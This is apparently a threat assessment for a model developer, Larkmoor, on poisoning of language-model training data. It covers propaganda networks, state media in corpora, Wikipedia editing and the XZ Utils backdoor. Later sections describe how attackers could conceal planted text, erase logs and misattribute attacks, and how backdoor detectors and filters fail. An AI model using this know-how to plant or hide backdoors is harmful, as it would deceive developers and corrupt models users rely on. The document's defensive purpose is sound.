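In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, only 5% of answers supported a false claim, a much smaller share than NewsGuard found. The two studies differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites, with links in 12% of NewsGuard's answers and 8% of the Harvard audit's. Most of the disagreement is about which questions to ask and what counts as repeating a claim.

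The Harvard audit also provides less evidence than its 416 answers suggest. It ran 13 English prompts eight times on each of four chatbots, all on one day in April 2025. Three of the chatbots gave nearly the same result each time, so the repetitions added little information. Almost all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 34 answers with a Pravda link, only four used it to support a false claim, but about ten presented the network as one source among "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

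The audit's case against grooming has a logical weakness. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links on all kinds of subjects, not just on narrow claims that other outlets had ignored, but a propagandist who understood search engines would choose those narrow claims. Lawfare, an American national security publication, describes how a story can saturate fringe outlets until chatbots that summarise the web repeat it.

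Later work supports a moderate reading. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked at how often chatbots refer to Russian state media. Odessa Journal, apparently describing the same study, reports that chatbots were asked 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for manipulative ones. Those figures include openly state-run outlets, and a chatbot may cite such an outlet without endorsing its claims. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) concluded that the story is "not quite a legitimate source for panic" and noted that the worst behaviour may disappear as developers update their models.

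None of these audits examined training, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

### From the crawl to the weights

The best evidence of the network's presence in training data is still DFRLab's count of roughly 40,000 English-language articles in Common Crawl, about 1% of the network's estimated yearly output in all languages. If such articles passed Olmo 3's filters at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, about 2,200 would remain, spread over the 207 false claims NewsGuard has catalogued and much ordinary news. Larkmoor estimated that shifting one belief about a well-covered subject could take 10,000 articles. The network also copies its text word for word between sites, and pipelines that remove near-duplicates would discard most of the copies. An obscure claim might need far less text, so these figures do not rule out an effect on some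 subjects.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes removing EU-sanctioned domains and those of the Pravda network from the Russian-language training data. The developers believe that nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before. If others follow, exposure will hurt a network after all, because developers will keep the domains that researchers have mapped out of the corpus. But NewsGuard warns that the operators can open new domains faster than developers can block them, and that the same stories remain available from the outlets the network copied.

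In the strongest work on those outlets so far, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies and conclude that governments already influence models through the training data. They found text coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training collections. When they trained a model further on such text, it became more favourable to the Chinese government, according to the summary by Li and colleagues. Commercial chatbots in the research also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

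The further-training experiment is the more convincing of the two because it compares a model with and without the added text. A difference between languages could have other causes, such as the opinions of ordinary Chinese writers or censors' deletion of criticism. The commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media considerably more often than the older ones did. This shows that the models have memorised the phrases, but they may not present them as their own views.

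Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages from outlets in a database of state media. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries, or 58 million articles not counting repeated copies from successive crawls.

In the English data, state media accounted for 0.36% of pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of state media pages from outlets whose governments control the content rose from 39% to 93%. Part of that rise comes from applying the 2025 classification to every year, which counts the American broadcaster Voice of America as a controlled outlet. With the 2022 classification, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

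Governments that publish propaganda have recently gained a larger share of the training data without doing anything new, mostly because many independent broadcasters have blocked crawlers since 2024. The number of pages from independent broadcasters in the corpus has fallen several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets has changed much less.

If Larkmoor's crawl resembled the 2025 data, its 970 million web pages would include about 1.8 million from state media, about 1.7 million of those from controlled outlets. These pages cover every subject and represent the views of dozens of governments, so they do not all push one belief. But they far outnumber the pages that the Pravda network has visibly placed in the same archive.

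The proportions are much higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, and over half of those, or roughly one Uyghur page in ten, came from outlets under government control. State media's share was 7.8% in Belarusian but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have far more text from other sources. A developer who wants to support small languages may have to choose between accepting this material and training on even less text.

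Whether this counts as poisoning depends on intent. A newspaper that prints the government's line for its readers is not attacking a language model, even if its text changes one. But Waight and colleagues warn that, now that the effect is known, states have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media to influence models. The *Nature* result raises *s* in the incentive sum for text that a state can publish openly, at no extra cost and with no penalty for exposure.

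### Editing Wikipedia for influence

Propaganda can get around a block on known propaganda sites through Wikipedia, which can carry the sites' claims under its own name. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that contributors steadily used Pravda sites as sources, which may get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT. Hershkovitz puts the total at more than 1,900 links in 44 language editions, mostly Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580).

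The links show that the network's pages reach a collection that most developers use. A developer who blocks the Pravda domains will still receive the sentences that cite them. But a link does not prove that the network planted it, because an ordinary editor looking for a source in a hurry could have added it in good faith.

In a more organised case, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven editors from mainland China in September 2021 and removed special powers from 12 others. The foundation spoke of infiltration and told the BBC that the editors' group had sought to advance China's aims. It also said that members had harassed and threatened other volunteers, in some cases physically. The group called the accusations baseless, and the foundation published no evidence that a government body had directed the group.

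These bans came more than a year before ChatGPT, so the editors were presumably trying to influence readers and control the Chinese-language community. But their method would also suit a poisoner, because an administrator can protect a page and block people who object, so a biased passage could stay in place for years. The incentive sum also seems to favour a poisoner, since each of the three chances is fairly high and the work mainly takes volunteers' time. The team raises its estimate for slow, organised editing in smaller language editions, where a handful of administrators can dominate.

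### Contracts, marketing and protest

Some governments buy this kind of influence openly. Companies that do political work for foreign governments in the United States must register with the Justice Department. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm owned by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, filed papers for a $6 million campaign on behalf of Israel. Most of the work was social media content for young Americans, but the contract also included websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

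The filing is an unusually clear written statement that a government's contractor would try to change what chatbots say. It does not specify whether the new websites were meant to influence chatbots through search or through training. Search is more likely, because the contract measured success in monthly views and a client who pays by the month will want results soon. The $6 million covers the whole campaign, so it is only an upper limit on what the client was paying for influence over chatbots. Even so, it is one of the few real prices that the team can compare with its guess of $20 million for *V*.

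Companies can buy similar services. Search engine optimisation, which raises a website's position in search results, dates from the 1990s, and the American Sunlight Project notes that a growing industry now tries to steer language models in the same way. A company that pays for hundreds of articles praising its own printers is doing roughly what researchers did when they planted text favouring HP over Epson. But advertising is legal, so self-promotion removes almost the whole penalty from the commercial rival's row in the table. Setting *F* to zero turns the loss of $5 million into a gain of $25,000. Larkmoor should therefore expect a great deal of flattering text from companies and very little covert sabotage of competitors. No published case yet shows that a promotion service changed a model through its training data.

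Activists have been the most open about their aims. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to computer code with subtle mistakes, designed to damage AI models. An anonymous source who claimed to work for a large American technology company told The Register that five people were involved, some of them at AI companies. The source's statement is the only evidence for this.

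The finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model encouraged the organisers, but it applies to a backdoor with a rare trigger. For faulty code without a trigger, the share of bad text probably matters more than the number of documents, and a few hundred files would be a tiny share of Larkmoor's 20 million. Defenders can also read a public appeal and block the addresses. Poison Fountain is good evidence that some people, possibly including insiders, want to poison models, but it doesn't yet show that any model has been harmed.

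Other protesters only want to stop developers taking their work without permission. Hershkovitz mentions artists who use Nightshade, a program that alters their pictures so that image models trained on them learn the wrong associations. These artists pose no threat to a developer who respects their wishes, so Larkmoor can lower *V* for some activists by leaving their material out.

### Incident claims and their sources

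Any figure for *p* depends on how many real attempts there have been, and published accounts often overstate that record. The 3.6 million articles are one example. American Sunlight Project calculated a yearly rate from ten sites it sampled in January and February 2025. NewsGuard turned this rate into a count for 2024 and wrote that the articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", though it had found links to only 92 of them. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* then describes the network's content as entering "the training data of major AI chatbots".

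By December the claims had grown again. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) says that the network published over three million items "in 2023 alone", and that many ended up in the training data of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Perplexity. Neither of the original reports had examined any company's training data.

Smaller details also change between reports. American Sunlight Project gives 955 visits for the network's American site in December 2024, while NewsGuard's report gives 955 as the average monthly visitors of a different site, Pravda-en.com. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. It doesn't affect the argument, since 955 is tiny by either measure.

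The Ukrainian Week also cites an unnamed survey in which 26% of British and American organisations said they had already faced data poisoning. Larkmoor's team wants such a figure for *p* but cannot use this one, because most organisations have no means of noticing a poisoned dataset, and respondents may have counted any bad data as an attack.

Hershkovitz's primer needs similar care. It cites academic papers for incidents supposedly traced to state-aligned contractors. Of these, the closest match to its claim about "AI middleware" services is a 2023 conference paper on attacks against database middleware. Judging by its title, that paper studies an attack technique rather than who carried out an attack.

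The primer also presents four "real-world" cases of poisoning. Researchers carried out two of them as demonstrations, one being the Wikipedia and LAION attacks and the other an attack on a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. In the third, Twitter users in 2016 deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages within 16 hours, but Tay learned directly from the people talking to it, so nobody had to get text into a corpus. The fourth is the Pravda network, which the primer says "successfully poisons AI training data", though the evidence it gives is links on Wikipedia and answers from chatbots.

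For each case, Larkmoor's team therefore records separately whether somebody meant to influence models, whether the text reached training data, and whether training on it changed a model. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks through lapsed domains and found none, and the team's table has no row for that search.

| Case | Intent to influence models | Presence in training data | Effect through training |
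|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Likely, but inferred from the design of the sites | In Common Crawl; unknown for finished corpora | Not shown |
| State media, including China's | Not shown, since the outlets also serve human readers | Yes, in public training corpora | Yes, in an experiment with Chinese state text |
| Infiltration of Chinese-language Wikipedia | Not shown, and it predates ChatGPT | Probable through snapshots, but unmeasured | Not tested |
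| Clock Tower X | Written into the contract, probably through search | Unknown | Not tested |
| Poison Fountain | Publicly declared | Unknown | Not shown |

No row has clear evidence in all three columns. Only text that governments publish under their own names has been shown to have an effect. A contractor and a protest group have stated their intent most clearly, but nobody has found their text in a model.

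On this evidence, the team ranks influence by states as the most likely threat, mostly through open publishing and patient editing. Promotion by companies comes next, followed by activists, who are willing but have so far chosen weak methods. The team rates criminals and hostile competitors as unlikely to poison the main corpus. It also gives sabotage by a state a low probability, because nobody has reported a case and the incentive sum is usually negative. The team keeps sabotage on the list because a hidden command in a widely used agent could cause a loss large enough to make up for a very small *p*.

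## Which traces can be hidden and which remain

In the incentive sum, *x* is the chance of exposure, which Larkmoor's team put at between 10% and 50% for everyone except the activist. To improve on these guesses, the team lists the records an attack would leave, who holds them and who could change them. It also splits *x* into two parts:

*x* = *d* × *a*

Here *d* is the chance that somebody discovers the manipulation, and *a* is the chance that they then identify the attacker. If *d* is 40% and *a* is 50%, *x* is 20%. Larkmoor cares mainly about *d*, because it can remove planted text without knowing who planted it.

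### Four aims of concealment

An attacker may try to make the planted text look ordinary. In text collected from the open web, it mostly has to get past software, because nobody reads a whole corpus. One person reading Larkmoor's trillion tokens day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 5,700 years. Early poisoning research tried to hide changes from the people who labelled the data, but Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to hide changes this way. Text planted in a small fine-tuning set may have to get past a human reviewer as well.

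An attacker may also try to restore the source after the developer has copied the altered version. Visitors then see nothing wrong, and the owner of a hacked website may never learn of the change. But restoring a page does not change the copies that others have already made, and on a site that records edits, it adds another entry.

An intruder may also delete records of access, such as the log entry for a login, while someone who publishes on their own website has no break-in to hide. Deleting these records mainly lowers *a*, but it also lowers *d* if the log was the only sign of a break-in. The planted text stays in the corpus either way, and a gap in the log can alert an administrator.

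Finally, an attacker may leave clues that point to another group, such as writing in that group's language or working during its usual hours. This does not prevent discovery, but it can still be worth the effort for a government, which may care more about whom people blame than about whether they find the text.

### Who holds each trace

Planted text can affect a model only if the developer copies it, so every successful attack leaves the developer with at least one copy. Larkmoor loses this advantage if it deletes its raw downloads after training or doesn't record where each document came from.

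The table covers that copy and seven other traces. Its entries are inferred from how such systems usually work, and individual sites and companies may differ. "State" means a government with legal power over whoever holds the record.

| Trace | Who holds it | Could an outsider alter it? | Could an intruder? | Could a state? | Copy that would expose the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in the corpus | The developer | No | Yes | Yes | Other crawls of the same page |
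| Page history | The encyclopaedia or code host | Can add entries but not remove them | Yes, with an administrator's account | Yes | Older exports, mirrors and programmers' own copies |
| Repeated crawls and web archives | Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and others | Only by asking them to remove the outsider's own pages | Yes | Yes | An archive that somebody else runs |
| Domain registration | The registrar and the registry | Can give false details for their own domain | Yes | Yes | Companies that save old registration records |
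| Dataset version history | The hub | Only for their own dataset | Yes, with the uploader's password | Yes | Files and hashes that earlier users saved |
| Server logs | The site's owner or hosting company | No | Yes | Yes | Logs sent immediately to a separate system |
| Account identities and payments | Platforms, banks and registrars | Can give false details | Rarely at every company involved | Yes, and it can issue genuine papers in false names | The other party's record of the same transaction |
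| The model's behaviour | The developer, and anyone who has the weights | No | Only by replacing the model | Only by making the developer replace it | Saved earlier versions of the model |

A state with power over a record's holder could alter any of these traces. But it would also need power over the holders of the other copies, who may be in several countries.

Ordinary web pages, which make up 97% of Larkmoor's corpus, rarely have a public history, so the team depends on repeated crawls. An archive that saves a page once a month has about a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts three days. But Larkmoor already has the altered version, so it only needs somebody else's copy from shortly before or after. If the two differ, the team knows that the page changed, though not whether anyone meant harm. Fewer copies exist of pages whose owners block crawlers.

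Registration records can show when a domain changed owners, but often not who bought it, because many registrars keep buyers' names private. If a domain on Larkmoor's list of trusted sites has a new owner, everything collected from it since the change is worth checking again.

On a dataset hub, the version history shows when a file changed and which account changed it. The uploader, or anyone with the uploader's password, may be able to delete old versions. A user who saved a hash of the original file can still prove that the new one differs. Larkmoor can save hashes of its own downloads with almost no effort.

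Companies commonly delete server logs after weeks or months to save space or protect privacy, so an attacker may not need to erase them. A model trained on the poisoned data may not appear for a year, and Hershkovitz describes "dormant poisoning", which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular input triggers it. By then the log of the original intrusion may be gone.

Account and payment records are the traces most likely to lead to a person. Somebody who buys a lapsed domain with their own bank card leaves a record that they can't later alter or delete. To see it, an investigator usually needs help from the company that holds it or a court order, which may be hard to get in another country.

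An attacker cannot remove what a model has learned from poisoned data, but the poisoning can still be hard to detect. On standard tests after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and a clean model scored 58.3%. When tested on ordinary command-line requests, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command.

### A reverted encyclopaedia edit

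Suppose an editor adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article at 09:40. The snapshot software copies the article at 10:05, and a volunteer reverts the edit at 10:30. Anyone who opens the article after that sees the correct text, so the volunteer has unknowingly helped to hide the attack.

Readers of the article no longer see the false claim, but the public history still lists the edit that added it and the edit that reverted it, with their times and account names. The snapshot keeps the claim, along with the number of the version that the software copied. An investigator can look up that number in the history and see that somebody reverted the version 25 minutes later.

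This works only if Larkmoor keeps the version numbers. If its software discards them when it extracts the text, the team has to search the history for the words of the claim. That is much slower, and the team must already know which claim is false.

Wikipedia administrators can hide an old version of a page from the public, for example because it contains private information. Somebody who controlled an administrator's account could use this power to hide a poisoned version, but snapshots that other people had already downloaded would still contain the text. The page history shows only the account that made an edit. The Wikimedia Foundation keeps the network addresses of registered editors for a limited time, so an inquiry that starts a year later may be unable to identify the person behind the account.

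### Text that does not show its purpose

If Larkmoor searched the corpus for a trigger it suspected, it might find nothing even if the corpus were poisoned. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They attacked a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and tried to make it rate any sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. When they added 50 training examples that named the film, the attack worked on every test sentence.

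A program then replaced words in the examples until nothing from the title remained, while keeping as much of the effect on the model as possible. With 50 of these examples, the attack still worked on 49% of the test sentences. The model's accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The method also worked, though less reliably, on a language model fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 poisoned examples that never mentioned the Apple iPhone, nearly 20% of the model's statements about the phone were negative.

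Many of the planted sentences were odd, such as "J flows brilliant is great", but honest reviews can be odd too. When the researchers ranked the training data by how strangely it read, they had to go through 622 examples to find 18 of the 50 planted ones. This kind of inspection was one of three defences they proposed that could weaken the attack but not completely stop it. They also called for better ways to document where a dataset comes from.

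Their examples still carried the wrong label, so a reader could see the lesson "this is positive". In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) removed the visible lesson as well. They made models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters answer one secret string of random tokens with another, although neither string appeared in the training data. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They designed each text so that training on it would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret strings.

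They had a defensive purpose. A publisher could plant such texts in its own archive and later test whether a developer had trained on it without permission. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the archive would have the right token among its 20 likeliest guesses only

20 ÷ 49,136 ≈ 0.04%

of the time. A handful of matches is therefore strong evidence. Only someone who knows the secret can run this test, however. If an attacker had planted it, Larkmoor would have almost no chance of finding it by trying random strings.

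Larkmoor would have a much better chance of finding the texts, because they are strings of unrelated words. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. To make them, an attacker also needs a comparable model to practise on and must know how the developer's software splits text into tokens. The secret answers were at most ten tokens long, and the models were not trained further afterwards, so the experiment does not show that anyone could teach a useful behaviour this way.

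The text in *Winter Soldier* hides its purpose but looks strange. Hu and colleagues accepted the opposite trade-off. Their prose documents resemble technical notes, such as a programmer's description of a routine repair, so a quality filter is unlikely to reject them. But each one contains the rule it is meant to teach, including the command that the agent should run. An investigator who discovered the command could search for it and probably find every copy.

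It may be possible to hide both, at least in some kinds of training. *AI Integrity* (2026), an overview of defences against backdoors, mentions poisoned datasets that get past filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is targeting. In experiments on a related effect, called subliminal learning, researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers who fine-tune in other ways have less to worry about. In the meantime, Larkmoor should want to know which model wrote any machine-generated text in its fine-tuning data.

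### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented example of patient concealment in a public project involves software, not training text. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to the mailing list of XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) presumes that the name is a pseudonym and reports no known malicious content in the first contributions.

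Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. In the spring of 2022, people on the mailing list complained that he was working too slowly and urged him to share the job. Collin answered that Jia Tan would have a bigger role. Many people believe that whoever was behind Jia Tan also invented the people complaining. BTW Media calls this a supported inference, not a confirmed finding.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 built a release for the first time. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. It also describes a change in July 2023 that reduced what an outside testing service could detect. Jia Tan gained control of the project's website in January 2024 and added the backdoor in February, apparently to let an attacker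 into other people's servers.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits (recorded changes to a project). The rest of Jia Tan's work looked like normal development, much like an enthusiastic newcomer's. The attacker disguised most of the backdoor as test data and put another part only in the packages that users downloaded, so even a careful reader of the public repository would have missed that part.

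Andres Freund, a programmer who described himself as "not a security researcher", found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that remote logins on some of his machines were using too much processor time. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. Most Linux users had not yet received either affected version.

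Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Freund considered whether an intruder had taken over the account, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. Securelist reports that the malicious code was added outside the account's usual working hours. It suggests that a second person may have used the account, that Jia Tan was in a hurry, or that a team ran the account. The times are weak evidence because they come from the contributor's own computer, and a careful attacker could have falsified them.

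Independent copies proved useful within a day. GitHub, which hosted the repository, disabled it after the disclosure, and this broke the links in Freund's message. Patrakov (2024) replied on the same mailing list with links to a mirror where investigators could still read the code. Liguori (2024) warned there that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key, which certifies that a release is genuine, and could have altered older packages too. A signature or hash gives no protection if the attacker can issue a new one, so Larkmoor should save its own hash of each file when it arrives rather than rely only on the supplier's.

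### From software to text

A contractor or an encyclopaedia editor could build trust in the same way, by making hundreds of honest contributions around a few planted ones. The files a newspaper delivers to Larkmoor can also differ from its website, much as the packages differed from the repository.

Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed down his machines. Planted text can't be discovered that way, because it does nothing until a model has learned from it. Experts could also take the backdoor's code apart and show that it had no innocent purpose, but they couldn't show that about a slanted paragraph on a territorial dispute, which might be somebody's honest opinion. Linux users could return to an older version of XZ Utils within days, but a developer might have to retrain a model to remove the effects of planted text.

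In other ways, poisoned text is harder to hide. A single package delivered the whole backdoor, but most poisoning attacks need hundreds of documents, any of which could lead an investigator to the rest.

The XZ Utils case is also little help in estimating how often patient attacks succeed. It is famous because the attack failed, and an undiscovered attack would not be in the literature.

### What extra resources buy

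An attacker with access to a closed source can plant less text, and less text leaves fewer traces. Suppose each planted document has a chance *c* of leading somebody to the operation. If the documents are independent of one another, the chance of discovery for *n* documents is

*d* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

With *c* at 0.1%, planting 250 documents gives a 22% chance of discovery. Posting the 6,300 comments that Larkmoor estimated an outsider would need raises the chance to 99.8%. If the outsider wrote more convincing comments and cut *c* to 0.01%, the chance would still be 47%. The formula probably overstates the attacker's risk, because real comments are not independent and a moderator may delete one as spam without investigating. Even so, it shows that an outsider cannot match an insider's advantage through good writing alone.

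Filters make ordinary-looking text more useful to an attacker. A filter that caught 99.9% of planted documents would force an attacker who needed 250 in the corpus to plant 250,000. *AI Integrity* makes a similar calculation in tokens, but cautions that a realistic filter would also discard much honest text. An attacker who can afford to train models and test texts against public filters can avoid planting many of the extra documents.

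An attacker with money can also use a real company to buy domains or supply data under the company's own name. The company's records would be genuine, which would give an investigator less reason to look further. But companies have employees, bank accounts and legal duties. The Clock Tower X contract became public because American law requires such firms to register. A larger operation also has more people who might talk, a problem a lone hobbyist doesn't have.

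Waiting helps an attacker hide, because logs expire and new accounts age. A state service has time to wait, but it cannot delete the copies of a snapshot that thousands of people in other countries have downloaded.

The incentive sum gives a rough idea of what concealment is worth to each attacker. If a state preparing sabotage cut *x* from 20% to 5%, its expected penalty would fall from $4 million to $1 million, and its overall loss from $7.5 million to $4.5 million, before the cost of the extra secrecy. Perfect concealment would save the commercial rival $5 million but the state seeking influence only $100,000, because exposure costs that state so little. Larkmoor should therefore expect saboteurs and rivals to work hard at hiding, and most propaganda to remain visible.

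## Detecting manipulation and identifying those behind it

Larkmoor's team can look for manipulation by searching the training text before a model learns from it, testing the finished model for hidden behaviour, or comparing a source with its older copies. Searching the text can prevent the harm altogether, but the team has to search a billion documents. Testing the model means examining only one object, but an enormous number of possible triggers could set off the hidden behaviour. A source's history can show when a text changed and sometimes who controlled it at the time, but the team needs a reason to check one source rather than another.

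### The false-alarm sum

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents have reached Larkmoor's corpus. The team has a detector that finds 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. It finds

0.9 × 250 = 225

poisoned documents, but it also flags

0.001 × 1 billion ≈ 1 million

honest ones. Only about one flag in 4,400 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work to get through them.

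The ratio is this poor because poisoned documents are very rare. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean document in every 4.4 million.

If the team only wants a clean corpus, it can delete all the flagged documents unread and lose 0.1% of its text. About 25 poisoned documents would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the team cannot tell from the flags whether anyone attacked, because the detector would flag about a million documents in a clean corpus too.

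An investigator can improve the ratio by searching only part of the corpus. The figures in the table apply only if all 250 documents are in the part searched.

| Part searched | Honest documents flagged | Poisoned documents found | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus (1 billion) | 1 million | 225 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Code files (20 million) | 20,000 | 225 | 1 in 90 |
| Encyclopaedia articles (1 million) | 1,000 | 225 | 1 in 5 |
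| Pages collected in one month from domains with new owners (say 100,000) | 100 | 225 | 2 in 3 |

Searching a random tenth of the corpus would not help, because it would leave out poisoned and clean documents in the same proportion. The team needs accurate outside information, such as a change of ownership or a warning about a supplier. If only 10 of the 250 poisoned documents came from the domains in the last row, the search would flag about 109 documents, of which nine would be poisoned.

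Researchers often leave out the false-positive rate, although the result depends heavily on it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters that screen the documents a chatbot looks up. Twelve did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice. In at least eight, the test poison had a telltale feature that a careful attacker could leave out, such as the user's question copied word for word.

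### Searching the training text

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested detectors against poison that has no trigger. Each training example paired a description of a programming task with Python code for it. In the poisoned examples, the description stayed the same but the code had a security flaw. Improta raised the poisoned share of the 1,200 training examples from zero to 20% in steps of five percentage points and fine-tuned three small models on each version.

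Two of the detectors examine how a trained model represents each example internally. Spectral signature analysis looks for examples that stand out from the rest, and activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups. The third, a program called Semgrep, checks the code against a list of known unsafe patterns without using the model. The table gives results for Semgrep and spectral analysis when 5% of the examples were poisoned.

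| Detector | Poisoned examples found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 58% | 30% |
| Spectral analysis, CodeT5+ model | 28% | 14% |
| Spectral analysis, AST-T5 model | 8% | 7% |
| Spectral analysis, CodeBERT model | 10% | 5% |

Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 of the 1,140 safe ones, or 7%. Activation clustering was erratic. With the same model and a training set containing no poison, one version labelled 61% of the examples as poisoned and another only 1%.

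At Semgrep's 7% rate, Larkmoor would get about 1.4 million false alarms from its 20 million code files. If 250 files contained planted flaws, only about one flag in 9,600 would be for one of them. Many of the other flagged files would probably contain flaws that programmers made by accident, so Larkmoor might want to discard them anyway.

Hershkovitz claims that studies "repeatedly show" detectors doing "only marginally better than chance" at realistic levels of poison, but he cites only Improta's study. When 5% of the examples are poisoned, about 5% of those a detector flags at random will be poisoned. Spectral analysis did about that well on two of the three models, but Semgrep did six times better. The lowest poisoned share the study tested, other than zero, was 5%, whereas 250 documents would be 0.000025% of Larkmoor's corpus. His claim may be true of many detectors, but one study of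 three small code models cannot establish it.

A later experiment, described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), supports him better. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of mathematics problems, then set several anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2%. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, although a random selection of that size would have caught about two. The poisoned examples were fluent and relevant, so they did not look unusual.

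Ordinary quality filters can favour poisoned text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of text from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty code to crawlers. A quality classifier used to build a public training dataset rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of English pages from a raw crawl. Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, so this comparison mainly shows that the project's text is tidy. The study also compared published collections of poisoned text with clean versions of the same material, and the shares that passed filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One filter, which measures how predictable text is, caught some documents with a rare trigger word, but published pipelines leave it out.

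Detection can work much better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 test collections, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%. It uses relationships among the images and captions in a collection, so Larkmoor could not apply it directly to plain text.

### Testing the finished model

IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes its results. Government evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, and research teams, who had no access to these test models, submitted detectors to tell them apart. The programme did not search for poisoned training data, because many organisations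 use models whose training data they cannot inspect.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models and when the team has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the unwanted behaviour to an input that causes it. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models.

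In a 2024 evaluation round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from poisoned ones, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers had made little difference to detection. But a weak trigger may be enough for an attacker who needs to get into only one of many computers.

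The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods "obsolete", despite four perfect scores. But those scores came from models with reliable triggers, and the programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters. The summary focuses more on triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, for which there are too many possible inputs to search.

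The programme also found "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that behave like backdoors. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use the grass to recognise a cow. A detector may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted. Even when a backdoor was planted deliberately, nobody can yet guarantee that it can be removed completely without damaging the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to repeat parts of the text that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to recite memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they capture the model's attention and narrow its range of answers. Running the scanner requires the model's weights, but not knowledge of what the backdoor does. Larkmoor has its own weights, but a customer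 who uses a model only through an online service does not.

According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

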